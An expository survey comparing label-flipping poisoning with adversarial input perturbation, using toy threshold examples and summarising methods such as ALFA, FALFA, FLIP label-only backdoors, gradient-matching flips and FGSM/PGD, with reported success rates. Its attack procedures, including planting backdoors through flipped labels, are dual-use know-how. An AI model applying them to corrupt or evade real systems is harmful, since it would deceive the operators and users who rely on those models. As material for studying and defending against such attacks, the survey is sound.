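# Label-flipping attacks and adversarial input perturbations compared: timing, visibility and lasting effects on model reliability

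## What the two attacks change, and when

Label flipping and adversarial input perturbation are two ways of making a machine-learning model give wrong answers. In a label-flipping attack, someone changes labels in the model's training data, for example by marking pictures of trucks as deer, so that training produces a faulty model. In an adversarial perturbation attack, someone alters an input that the trained model would have judged correctly, such as a photograph or an email, so that the model errs on it. The alteration is usually slight, and the model itself does not change. Both attacks belong to adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on learning systems and defences against them. Much of the argument over which attack is more dangerous goes back to differences in what the attacker changes and when.

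### Supervised learning and the decision boundary

Both attacks are easiest to follow in supervised learning, where an algorithm trains on labeled examples. Each example is a pair (x, y), where x is the input, such as the pixels of a picture or the measurements of a network connection, and y is its label, such as "truck" or "intrusion". The algorithm looks for a function f that maps inputs to labels with a small loss, which measures the error on the training examples. A classifier is a function that chooses among a fixed set of classes. It divides the space of possible inputs into regions, and the border between the regions is the decision boundary.

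Training produces a function, which the operator applies to new, unlabeled inputs during deployment. This procedure assumes that the later data have the same distribution as the training set. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) calls this assumption stationarity. An attacker can break it by making either the training pairs or the later inputs unrepresentative.

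A toy classifier whose input is a single number shows the difference between the two attacks. The training data contain three examples of class A, at 1, 2 and 3, and three of class B, at 7, 8 and 9. The algorithm takes the mean of each class, which gives 2 and 8, and puts a threshold halfway between them, at 5. The classifier labels anything below 5 as A and anything above 5 as B. Suppose this threshold is correct for genuine inputs, so those above 5 really are Bs.

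### Moving an input

The attacker takes a B with a value of 5.5 and lowers the value by 0.6, to 4.9. This is below the threshold of 5, so the classifier answers A. The object is still a B, just as a stop sign with a few stickers on it is still a stop sign. The attack causes one error because it does not move the threshold, and the classifier still labels the next B at 5.5 correctly.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, give the general form. The model has parameters θ, which training has already fixed. The attacker replaces x by x + δ and picks the δ that does the most harm:

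maximise loss(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ in an allowed set S.

For images, a common choice of S lets every pixel change by at most ε, the perturbation budget. Researchers usually keep ε small enough that a person would see no difference between the original and altered images. In the toy case, a budget of 0.6 is enough to push 5.5 across the threshold, but 0.4 is not. *DeepFool* (2015), a method for finding small perturbations, looks for the smallest change that alters the answer and calls the size of that change the classifier's robustness at that point. In the toy case, robustness is the distance to the threshold, which is 0.5 at 5.5 and 3 at 8.

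### Moving a label

In a label-flipping attack, the attacker acts before training and can change only labels. Suppose the attacker relabels the point 7 as an A. Class A becomes {1, 2, 3, 7}, with a mean of 3.25, and class B becomes {8, 9}, with a mean of 8.5, so the threshold moves to 5.875. The classifier now misclassifies every B between 5 and 5.875, including the unaltered one at 5.5. The relabelled point lies above the new threshold, so the classifier still assigns it to B despite its new label, and the errors occur on other inputs. Correcting the label in the data file is not enough to fix them, because the threshold stays at 5.875 until someone retrains the model on the corrected data.

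Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2022), in *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination*, state this attack as an optimisation problem too. The attacker replaces the true labels y₁, …, yₙ by labels z₁, …, zₙ and leaves every input alone:

maximise error(f_z), where f_z is the function that training produces from the pairs (xᵢ, zᵢ), and at most L of the zᵢ differ from the yᵢ.

An attacker who perturbs inputs works against a model whose parameters are fixed, but one who flips labels has to anticipate what model the training algorithm will produce from the altered data. Finding the best set of flips is NP-hard, so attackers use heuristics.

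With L = 1, relabelling a B at position x as an A moves the threshold to (54 − x)/8, which is 5.875 for the point 7, 5.75 for 8 and 5.625 for 9. The most harmful B to flip is therefore the one closest to class A. Random label noise, meaning wrong labels that fall on examples by chance, can hit any B and also hits As, so its errors can cancel, whereas an attacker chooses flips that all move the threshold in the same direction. For example, relabelling the point 3 as a B would move the threshold down to 4.125, but if both 3 and 7 carry the wrong label, the threshold returns to 5.

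The label-flipping budget L is a number of training examples, while the perturbation budget ε is a distance within one input. In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026) ran both attacks on the same network-intrusion data, flipping labels in up to 20% of the labelled rows and perturbing inputs by 0.05 to 0.50 in standardised units. Neither budget's definition determines which share of flips corresponds to which ε. Any claim that one attack is stronger than the other therefore depends on the budgets chosen, which are worth checking before accepting the claim.

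### Where the distinction in time comes from

The division by time goes back to Barreno and colleagues, who used a network intrusion detector as their running example. They called an attack "causative" if it alters training by influencing the training data. An "exploratory" attack uses techniques that leave training unchanged, such as probing the detector to find an intrusion it misses. The exploratory category was broader than what people now call evasion because it also included attacks that only gather information about the model.

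*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) recasts the scheme as a game in which the defender picks a learning algorithm and the attacker picks two procedures, one for corrupting the training data and one for corrupting the data later used to evaluate the model. An exploratory attack uses only the second procedure. By the time Biggio and Roli published *Wild Patterns* (2017), "poisoning" and "evasion" had become the more common names. In both papers, a causative attacker may also corrupt the evaluation data.

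The 2006 paper also analyses a detector similar to the toy classifier. The detector accepts as normal everything inside a sphere of fixed radius around the mean of its training data, and it retrains on new points only if it has accepted them. An attacker who wants a particular intrusion to pass sends points at the edge of the sphere, on the side facing that intrusion, and each retraining moves the centre slightly towards it. If the detector started with N legitimate points, moving the centre by D radii takes at least N(e^D − 1) attack points, which is about 1.7N for one radius and 6.4N for two. This attacker inserts points rather than flipping labels, but the attack works the same way as the one that moved the toy classifier's threshold from 5 to 5.875, by shifting a mean that determines the boundary. The bound assumes that all the new data come from the attacker, which is the worst case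 for the defender.

Barreno and colleagues trace the theory of learning under attack to Michael Kearns and Ming Li, whose result implies that a learner that must keep its error rate at 10% can in general tolerate an adversary who controls no more than about 9% of the training points. For evasion attacks, Biggio and Roli point to work on spam filters from 2004 and 2005, in which a few well-chosen changes to the words of a message got it past a linear classifier. Biggio and Roli wrote partly to correct a widespread belief that the field began with deep networks. That belief arose from the attention given to *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which found that a hardly perceptible change to an image could make a deep network misclassify it.

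### The current definitions

The standard reference is now *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It keeps the division by stage. During training, an attacker might control part of the data, the labels, the model's parameters or the algorithm's code, and can use any of these for a poisoning attack. During deployment, an attacker can mount an evasion attack, which modifies a test input so that it stays similar to the original but changes the model's prediction.

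The glossary defines label flipping as data poisoning by an adversary who is "restricted to changing the training labels". The taxonomy's similar-sounding term "label limit" means the opposite, that the attacker does not control the labels. The body of the document uses label flipping more broadly, to include generating new training examples with wrong labels. In the toy example, adding a second point at 7 with the label A, while the original 7 remains a B, moves the threshold only to 5.625. Flipping the original label moves it to 5.875, because this removes an example from one class as well as adding one to the other.

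Clean-label poisoning is related to label flipping, but the attacker alters training inputs and leaves their labels correct. If the attacker moves the B at 9 to 11, the mean of class B rises to about 8.67 and the threshold to about 5.33, though every label is still correct. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned data, notes that such examples pass inspections that would immediately expose a flipped label.

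A backdoor is a behaviour planted in training that appears only when an input carries a chosen pattern, the trigger. The attacker usually stamps the trigger on some training images and relabels them as the class they want the model to predict, which changes both inputs and labels. In deployment, the attacker must also add the trigger to each input they want the model to get wrong.

Some label-flipping attacks, however, also plant backdoors. *Label Poisoning is All You Need* (2023) introduced FLIP, which creates a backdoor by changing only labels and so counts as label flipping under the NIST glossary. It chooses flips that steer training along the path a conventionally backdoored model would have taken. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, reproduced the attack on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes, by flipping 1,500 of the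 50,000 training labels, or 3%. No training image carried the trigger, yet the trained network classified 99.7% of the triggered truck pictures as "deer". Its clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test images it classified correctly, fell only from 92.6% to 89.5%.

The line between "before training" and "after training" also doesn't separate the two attacks when the target is an in-context model, which receives labelled examples together with the query and works out the task from them without changing its weights. Nassiri and colleagues attacked tabular foundation models of this kind, supplying 2,000 labelled rows with each query. An attacker can flip the labels in those rows long after the developers have finished training. With 20% of the rows affected, the accuracy of one model, TabICL, dropped to 88%, while another, TabPFN-2.5, stayed at about 99%. The two attacks still differ in which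 data they corrupt, since label flipping alters the examples that teach the task and input perturbation alters the case to be judged.

### What the attacker wants and knows

An attacker may want general damage or chosen errors. Barreno and colleagues classify attacks along two axes. One runs from indiscriminate to targeted attacks. The other separates availability attacks, which cause so many errors that the system becomes unusable, from integrity attacks, which let particular harmful inputs through. "Targeted" has since gained a second meaning, which Biggio and Roli separate from the first. An attacker can choose which inputs are misclassified, and can also choose which wrong answer they receive.

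Plain label flipping aims at general damage. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) describes it as indiscriminate, based on tests in which flipping 20% of the labels lowered a logistic regression's accuracy on handwritten digits by about seven points. A random forest, which pools the votes of many decision trees, never lost more than 0.75 points, so even general damage depends a good deal on the model. An attacker can also flip labels to cause chosen errors, as FLIP demonstrates, but this calls for different flips. If the attacker in the toy case cares only about the input at 5.5, relabelling 9 is better than relabelling 7, because it moves the threshold to 5.625, just far enough to misclassify that input, and causes fewer other errors that might reveal the attack. Perturbation, by contrast, inherently targets chosen inputs. To cause general damage,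 the attacker would have to alter a great many inputs or find one change that works on most of them.

The attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box, meaning full knowledge of the system, to black-box, meaning little more than the ability to submit inputs and read the answers. Xiao and colleagues assume full knowledge of the training data and the algorithm because they want to measure the worst that label flips can do. Vassilev and colleagues list label flipping as a simple black-box strategy, but warn that it may require a large share of corrupted examples to make a model fail. An attacker who perturbs inputs with white-box access can see that the threshold is 5. Without that access, the same attacker can submit 5.3, then 5.1, then 4.9, and stop when the answer changes. For more complex models, black-box attackers usually work from a copy. Nassiri and colleagues trained a small network to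 imitate the target model's outputs, computed perturbations against the imitation and then used them on the target. Biggio and Roli stress that even a black-box attacker knows something about the system. For example, anyone who attacks an animal classifier knows that it learned from pictures of animals.

### Where the three views part

Researchers largely agree on these points, but they hold three views on which of the differences should count most in explaining what makes a model unreliable. These views differ in emphasis and don't divide the field into camps. Battista Biggio, for example, co-wrote both the label-flipping study by Xiao and colleagues and an early treatment of perturbation, *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017).

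Some people consider corrupted labels the graver threat because a single false label can move the threshold and keep causing errors on inputs the attacker never sees. *SAGE* attributes these "long-lasting effects" to the fact that poisoning happens during training, whereas evasion manipulates test inputs and leaves the model itself uncorrupted. Others consider perturbed inputs the graver threat because they can cause errors even when every label is correct and training puts the threshold in the right place. The B at 5.5 is still only 0.5 away from a wrong answer, and an attacker can move it that far without access to the training data.

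On the third view, both attacks exploit the same weakness, the short distance between many inputs and the boundary, and whether the attacker moves the input or the boundary matters less. The toy case gives this some support. Before the flip, an attacker had to lower a B at 6.2 by more than 1.2 to get it past the threshold, but after the flip, lowering it by anything over 0.325 is enough. Whether real models behave this way is an empirical question, as is most of what divides the other two views: how easily attackers can access labels or inputs, whether anyone notices, how long a faulty model stays in use, and how well the known defences protect against the attacks.

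## The view that corrupted labels are the graver threat

The argument for this view is that an attacker who corrupts training labels once can affect everyone who uses the model, because the operator then trains the faulty model and runs it on all their inputs. If a model classifies a million items a day and wrong labels have lowered its accuracy by one percentage point, it makes 10,000 extra errors a day on unaltered inputs until someone replaces it.

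Researchers who survey poisoning attacks argue similarly. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, call these attacks "more covert and destructive" than attacks on finished models, and warn of biases and backdoors that "persist across deployments". Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, stress that attacks confined to training "require no access to test-time inputs". They also think such attacks are easy to start, because people who build datasets often collect material from anonymous sources on the web, whereas traditional security isolates a system from the outside world.

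These authors write about poisoning in general, which includes inserted examples and altered images as well as flipped labels. Whether their case holds for labels alone depends on how much damage corrupted labels can do by themselves. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) describes an incident that comes close to pure label corruption. A group of extremists tried to corrupt Google's image search by submitting unaltered pictures of portable ovens on wheels with the tag "Jewish baby strollers".

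### What practitioners fear

Interviews in industry gave the view much of its standing. For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), a team at Microsoft, asked 28 organisations which single attack would affect them most. Ten answers named poisoning and four named backdoored models. Only two named adversarial examples, and none named adversarial examples in the physical world, such as stickers on a road sign. (The published counts add up to 29.)

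The question concerned damage rather than likelihood, and the answers partly reflect which organisations took part. Of the 28, 22 worked in security-sensitive fields such as finance and healthcare. Kumar and colleagues suspect that poisoning was prominent partly because of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users taught to post offensive messages in 2016. Tay learned from conversations, so the attack did not require label flipping. They also suggest that physical adversarial examples ranked low because the organisations had no cars or drones.

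In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) asked 139 practitioners about their security worries before describing any attack. The practitioners mentioned poisoning seven times, evasion three times, and ordinary security problems such as access control 35 times. They reported three actual incidents of evasion and two of poisoning, although the people behind two of the evasion reports doubted that anyone had intended the errors. One of the poisoning reports described something very like label flipping. Employees of a partner company who were hired to label training data felt threatened by automation and either stalled or sabotaged the work. The most common reason for dismissing poisoning was that outsiders could not reach the training data, but that would not protect against labellers like these.

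Newer surveys do little to settle the ranking. Security Boulevard's *Survey Surfaces Rising Tide of Cyberattacks Involving AI* (2025) reports that 26% of respondents worked for organisations that had suffered data poisoning, which is hard to reconcile with two incidents among 139 practitioners three years earlier. The survey's sponsor, ISMS.online, sells a compliance platform, and respondents may have counted any bad data as poisoning. In Darktrace's *The Attack Surface*, another vendor's survey, 34% named risks to model integrity as a top concern, against 61% for exposure of sensitive data, but the integrity category combines poisoning with adversarial attacks. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) had only 12 respondents. Their concern about attacks on machine learning correlated with a background in cybersecurity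 but not in machine learning, so any ranking probably depends on whom the researchers ask.

*Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) assigns poisoning a "high-impact, low-frequency" profile, which fits the interviews fairly well. It rates the business relevance of adversarial inputs as high for autonomous vehicles and lower for standard business analytics. Practitioners seem to fear poisoning because of the damage it could do rather than because they see it often. They also said little about label flipping, so the evidence that corrupted labels are the graver threat has to come mainly from experiments.

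### How an attacker chooses the flips

The search for the most harmful flips is a two-level problem, a structure that Cinà and colleagues use to describe poisoning attacks of many kinds:

outer level: choose labels z₁, …, zₙ, at most L of them false, to maximise loss(θ*, V);

inner level: θ* is the set of parameters that minimises the total training loss on (x₁, z₁), …, (xₙ, zₙ).

V is a set of correctly labelled examples that represents the inputs the model will meet later. The attacker controls the outer level, and the victim's training algorithm solves the inner one. The problem takes a lot of computation because the attacker can score a set of flips exactly only by training a model on the data with those labels flipped. With 1,000 examples in two classes and 100 flips, the number of possible sets has 140 digits. Practical attacks therefore need a way to estimate a flip's effect with less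 computation.

The early work attacked support vector machines. A support vector machine separates two classes with a boundary that leaves as wide a gap as possible, and only examples at the edge of the gap, inside it or on the wrong side affect where the boundary goes. An example deep inside its own class has no influence until someone flips its label, which puts it on the wrong side. Battista Biggio, Blaine Nelson and Pavel Laskov tried both random and chosen flips in 2011. Goldblum and colleagues recount that the chosen flips did damage even when the learner used a training method meant to be robust.

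A year later Han Xiao, Huang Xiao and Claudia Eckert showed that random flips can do far less damage than the best-chosen ones, and proposed a heuristic called ALFA for finding more damaging flips. ALFA lists every training example twice, once with each label, then alternates between choosing which copy of each to keep and retraining the support vector machine.

Chang, Dobbie and Wicker (2023), in *Fast Adversarial Label-Flipping Attack on Tabular Data*, adapted the idea to neural networks in a method they call FALFA. It looks for labels that a poisoned model fits easily but that an honest model would consider badly wrong:

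minimise loss(f′, y′) − loss(f, y′), with at most L of the labels y′ false.

Here the model f is trained on the true labels and f′ on the false labels y′. For a two-class model with the usual cross-entropy loss, this difference is linear in the labels once both models are fixed. Finding the best flips is then a linear programme, which standard software solves quickly.

The attacker first trains a model on the clean labels, then flips L labels at random and trains a second model on the result. For each example, the attacker compares the log-odds that the clean and poisoned models give to the true label. If the clean model gives it a probability of 60% and the poisoned model 30%, the log-odds differ by 1.25. If the probabilities are 95% and 90%, they differ by 0.75. The attacker flips the labels of the L examples with the largest differences, so the first of these examples would be chosen before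 the second. Retraining the poisoned model on the new labels in effect pushes it further in the direction in which it has already drifted. The attacker repeats the comparison and retraining until the labels stop changing, which took two rounds on average.

Chang and colleagues tested FALFA on ten small tabular datasets, flipping 10% of the labels. Random flips lowered their neural network's accuracy by about one point on average. FALFA lowered it by between 2.3 and 11.6 points, averaging 7.6, and ALFA was about as effective, averaging 7.4. FALFA's main advantage over ALFA was speed. On the dataset where FALFA was slowest, it took 22 seconds, while ALFA took 406. FALFA did the least damage on a dataset where the model trained on clean labels was right only 66% of the time, so there was less accuracy to lose.

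### Labels that imitate a harmful gradient

Another shortcut is to attack one training step at a time, ignoring the finished model. Each step moves the parameters against the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. In federated learning, many participants keep their own data and send only model updates, which a central server typically averages. A participant who can send arbitrary numbers can send a gradient that cancels the others' updates. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels*, asked how close an attacker could come to doing the same harm by sending only gradients computed from real inputs with false labels.

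Their attacker picks labels that minimise the inner product ⟨g, g̃⟩, where g is the gradient from the true labels and g̃ is the gradient after the flips. A small or negative value means the poisoned step makes little progress in the honest direction or goes backwards. In logistic regression with several classes, an example with input x adds (p_c − t_c)x to the gradient for class c, where p_c is the probability the model gives that class and t_c is 1 if the example carries that label and 0 otherwise. The label enters linearly, so the attacker can evaluate each example separately without training anything. The most harmful label for an input is the class whose score on that input the honest step would lower the most. The attacker flips the examples for which switching to that label reduces the inner product the most.

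El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi prove that this rule gives the best possible flips for a single step when the server averages the gradients. They leave open the problem of finding the best attack on a whole training run, which need not consist of the best flips at each step. In tests on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, the chosen flips generally did more harm than the same number of random ones, and altering 5% of the labels was enough to reduce accuracy or make training unstable. The attack also worked on a small neural network when the server replaced the average with a median or discarded extreme values, two common precautions against malicious participants. In those tests it did nearly as much damage as an attack that sends made-up gradients.

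For the same total number of flips, access to many examples often helped the attacker more than permission to flip a large share of a few. With more examples to choose from, the attacker is more likely to find ones whose flipped labels do a lot of harm.

This experiment supports the claim that changing labels alone can do serious damage, but it gives less support to the claim that doing so once has lasting effects, because the attacker reads the model's parameters and picks new flips in every round. Someone who corrupts a label file once, before training starts, can do neither. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi suggest that such an attacker could train a substitute model and use it to choose flips, probably with weaker results.

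### Why chosen errors do not average out

Random label errors often do little harm in a large dataset, and deep networks in particular can tolerate a great many of them. People who work with large datasets often expect the same of any small number of wrong labels, but this expectation fails against an attacker. In their work on malicious errors, Michael Kearns and Ming Li showed that if a learner must keep its error rate below e, no learning method can in general tolerate an attacker who supplies a share e/(1 + e) or more of the training examples.

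A small example shows where the formula comes from. Suppose that either of two rules could be the correct one, and that they disagree only on one kind of input, which makes up 10% of the total. Among 1,000 honest examples, 100 are of this kind, all labelled correctly. The attacker adds 100 more of the same kind with the opposite label, which is 9.1% of the resulting 1,100 examples. The labels on the disputed inputs are now split evenly. The data would look the same if the other rule were true, so the learner can do no better than guess, and a wrong guess gives it an error rate of 10%. More data does not help if the attacker's share stays the same, because the split remains even.

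Random label noise would have a different effect here. If 10% of the labels were wrong by chance, about ten of the 100 disputed examples would carry the wrong label, and the other 90 or so would still support the true rule. With more data, that majority would become more certain.

Kearns and Li's attacker may supply whole examples, including the inputs, whereas a label-flipping attacker can change only the labels. If that attacker can flip any label in the original 1,000 examples, 50 flips, or 5%, are enough to split the disputed examples evenly, since each flip removes a correct label and adds a false one. But an attacker who is one annotator among many and receives a random tenth of the data will see only about ten disputed examples, and flipping all ten leaves the split at 90 to 10. This annotator would need to handle half of the dataset to force a tie. This may partly explain why broad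 access helped the attacker so much in El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi's experiments.

The bound describes a worst case. It shows that some pairs of rules can be confused in this way, but a given dataset may not have a group of inputs where so few false labels would be decisive.

### Random flips and the choice of model

The damage also depends on the model. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, flipping 20% of the labels lowered accuracy on handwritten digits by about seven percentage points for logistic regression (from 90%), five for a linear support vector machine, and less than one for a random forest (from 95%).

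The study does not test an explanation for this gap, but its design suggests one. The flips were random, so each selected digit could receive any of the nine wrong labels. Even with 20% of labels flipped, about 80% of the images of a given digit keep the correct label, and each wrong label accounts for only around 2%. A decision tree can confine the effect of a wrong label to a small region of similar images. The trees in a forest normally train on different samples of the data, so they make different mistakes, and the correct answer usually wins the vote. Logistic regression applies one set of weights per class to every image, so a wrong label on one image changes the weights used for all the others.

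If this is right, the forest should be much more vulnerable to errors that all push its predictions in the same direction. The same study's backdoor experiment, which stamped a white square on some training images and relabelled them all as zero, provides some evidence for this. With only 5% of the training images affected, the random forest classified every stamped test digit as a zero, while its accuracy on unaltered digits barely changed. This attack changes the images as well as the labels, so it tests label flipping only indirectly. A direct test would train the forest on unaltered images with chosen labels flipped.

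The measurements are also fairly coarse. The authors trained on 8,000 images, tested on 2,000 and used a single random seed. The forest's loss of 0.75 points is only 15 test images, which could easily be chance, while logistic regression's loss of seven points is 141 images. On a second dataset, of clothing pictures, the support vector machine lost slightly more accuracy with 10% of the labels flipped than with 20%, which gives an idea of how much results vary between runs.

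These results give mixed support to the view that corrupted labels are the graver threat. Even careless flips can do lasting damage to a model, as they did with logistic regression, but sometimes they are almost harmless, as with the forest. An attacker who wants reliable results therefore has to choose carefully which labels to flip.

### Planting a backdoor with labels alone

General damage has a drawback for the attacker because the operator may discard a model whose accuracy falls. A backdoor avoids this by leaving most of the model's behaviour intact. FLIP, the label-only method from *Label Poisoning is All You Need*, plants a backdoor by matching training steps. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi use a similar approach for a different purpose.

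The attacker starts by privately training a model with an ordinary backdoor, for example by adding triggered pictures of trucks with the label "deer", and records its parameters as training proceeds. The victim never receives this model. The attacker then returns to one of the recorded points, θ, and compares two possible next steps. One uses the batch with the triggered pictures and leads to parameters θ′. The other replaces those pictures with their clean versions, lets the labels vary, and leads to φ′. The attacker adjusts the labels to reduce

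‖θ′ − φ′‖² / ‖θ′ − θ‖²,

which is the squared distance between the two results relative to the length of the backdoored step. Repeating this at many recorded points gives labels that make clean pictures push the model in nearly the same direction as triggered ones would.

These labels are "soft", meaning that each picture has a probability for every class. Human annotators normally give a single class, so the attacker has to round each soft label to one class. FLIP ranks the pictures by how much more weight the optimised label gives to some wrong class than to the true one, then flips the labels of as many pictures from the top of the list as the budget allows.

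On CIFAR-10, flipping 1,000 of the 50,000 labels (2%) caused the trained network to classify 99.4% of triggered trucks as deer. Clean accuracy fell from 92.4% to 90.7%. The trigger was a faint wave pattern across the whole picture. With small patches in the four corners instead, 300 flips gave a success rate of 95.3% and lowered clean accuracy by only half a point.

The attack was less effective under other conditions. With a trigger of three altered pixels, even 1,500 flips gave a success rate of only 30%. With the wave pattern and a different network design, VGG-19, 1,000 flips gave 48% and 1,500 gave 70%. The attack also works best when the attacker knows the victim's training set and network in advance. Still, 1,500 flips designed for one network reached 98% on a related one. When the victim adapted only the last layer of a large pretrained model, the rate dropped to about 40%.

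The choice of pictures matters a great deal, since relabelling random trucks as deer took roughly ten times as many flips to plant the backdoor and caused a correspondingly large loss of accuracy. Dey and Islam examined 1,500 flips made by FLIP for the truck-to-deer backdoor and found that 1,297 fell on trucks and 1,209 carried the label "deer". The 1,500 flips were only 3% of the CIFAR-10 training set, but they put false labels on about a quarter of its 5,000 pictures of trucks.

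Labels can also come from another model. In knowledge distillation, a developer trains a student model on clean pictures, using the outputs of an existing teacher model as labels. Researchers had regarded this as a defence, and an ordinary backdoored teacher did pass its backdoor on in only 0.2% of cases. A variant of FLIP gets around the defence by supplying soft labels directly. It also has a better trade-off between attack success and clean accuracy than the version with rounded labels, because the attacker can use the full range of probabilities.

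Label-only backdoors are strong evidence that a small number of false labels can give an attacker precise control. A budget of 2% is also modest for the field. The survey *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) reports that most poisoning papers assume the attacker alters 10 to 30% of the training data, and it contrasts this assumption with the access outsiders have in practice.

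Yet a backdoor does not fit the original argument well. On ordinary inputs, the backdoored CIFAR-10 model performs only slightly worse than one without the backdoor. To get the 99.4%, the attacker must add the trigger to each input, and so loses the advantage of not having to touch inputs after training. The same survey of practitioners found that outsiders had access to both training and test data, as a backdoor requires, in only 4.7% of cases. An attacker without access to test inputs can still use false labels to make the model misclassify a particular unaltered picture, but must know before training which picture that will be.

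## The view that perturbed inputs are the graver threat

Unlike a backdoor, an adversarial perturbation requires only a change to the input, and it works even on models whose developers checked every label. People who send spam or malware already control the inputs they send, so they can attack a filter without access to its training data. They also have little use for a general loss of accuracy. Someone who writes a malicious PDF benefits greatly if the filter misclassifies that file, but gains nothing from 10,000 extra errors a day on other people's files.

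The view also rests on a long record of failed defences. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe resistance to small perturbations as a "toy" problem that remains "largely unsolved to this day". They don't rank evasion above poisoning, and they describe the poisoning of language models as also hard to define and measure. But their paper supports the view's main premise, that a decade of research has not made models trained on clean data safe from slightly altered inputs.

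Researchers measure this with robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under the worst perturbation they can find within the budget. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) reports that an ordinary image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 had a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0%. The budget was 8/255, which lets each colour value change by at most 8 on its scale from 0 to 255. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini et al., 2019) states that even where a model is more accurate than people, an attacker can often reduce its accuracy to the level of random guessing.

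### Why many tiny changes add up

A linear classifier shows how a barely visible change can alter an answer. It multiplies each of an input's d features by a weight, adds a constant and chooses the class by the sign of the total:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b.

Suppose the attacker may change every feature by at most ε. To raise the score as far as possible, the attacker adds ε to each feature with a positive weight and subtracts ε from each feature with a negative one. To lower the score, the attacker does the reverse. Either way, the score moves by

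ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|).

Suppose a linear classifier gives each of an image's 28 × 28 = 784 pixels a weight of either 0.05 or −0.05, and brightness values lie between 0 and 1. The image has a score of 3, so the classifier puts it in the positive class. Changing one pixel by 0.1 moves the score by only 0.005. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.1, each in the direction that lowers the score, reduces it by 3.92 to −0.92, and the classifier puts the image in the negative class. If a coin toss decided the direction for each pixel, most of the changes would cancel and the score would typically move by about 0.14.

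Real networks show the same difference between random and chosen changes. Szegedy and colleagues tested two small neural networks on handwritten digits. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused no errors on the training images. Perturbations computed for each network averaged about 0.06 by the same measure and made it misclassify every image. With so much random noise that the digits were hardly readable, about half of the answers were still correct.

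Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used the linear argument to explain why such perturbations exist. If a model has d features and an average absolute weight of m, changing each feature by at most ε can move the score by up to εmd. As long as the weights don't shrink as features are added, this maximum shift grows in proportion to d, even though ε stays fixed. If the weights shrink in proportion to 1/√d, which keeps the effect of random noise constant, the maximum shift grows only as √d. If they shrink as 1/d, it does not grow.

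Goodfellow and his co-authors tried the attack on a logistic regression that told handwritten 3s from 7s. The model misclassified 1.6% of the original digits and 99% of the perturbed ones. The attack could change each pixel by up to 0.25. Nearly every pixel in these images is either ink or background, so people can still read the digits after a change of that size.

### Computing the perturbation

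In a deep network, the effect of one pixel depends on the others, so an attacker cannot read each pixel's effect from a single list of weights. The attacker instead uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as each pixel value rises. Developers already compute gradients with respect to the parameters during training, and the same procedure gives the gradient the attacker needs.

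Lin, Dang and colleagues (2021), in *ML Attack Models*, derive the one-step attack from a linear approximation. For a small change δ,

loss(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ loss(θ, x, y) + ∇ₓloss(θ, x, y) · δ.

This has the same form as the linear classifier's score, with the gradient in place of the weights. If no pixel may change by more than ε, the right-hand side is largest when every pixel moves by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss:

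x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓloss(θ, x, y)).

This is the fast gradient sign method, introduced by Goodfellow and his co-authors. An attacker who wants a wrong answer t computes the loss for t and moves the input in the direction that lowers it, x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓloss(θ, x, t)). Either version takes one gradient computation, whereas the FALFA attacker has to train a network, flip labels and train again. With a budget of 0.25, the method made a neural network misclassify 89.4% of handwritten digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. Changing a photograph by about the smallest step that an eight-bit image can record was enough to alter the answer of GoogLeNet, a leading image classifier at the time.

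The linear approximation holds only near the starting point. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that, in networks made up of many linear pieces, an image and its perturbed version usually lie on different pieces. The networks also bent more sharply along the gradient sign direction than along random directions. These results count against the claim that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly, although the one-step attack often works.

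It also suggests why several small steps do better than one large one. The stronger attack recomputes the gradient after each step:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓloss(θ, xᵗ, y))).

Here α is the step size, and the projection Π moves any pixel outside the budget back to the nearest permitted value. With a budget of 8/255 and steps of 2/255, a colour value that starts at 100 might go to 102, 104, 106 and 108. A fifth step would take it to 110, so the projection returns it to 108. If the gradient for that pixel later changes sign, the value drops to 106. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used these settings with ten steps to perturb training images and 40 steps to test their models. They started from a random point within the budget.

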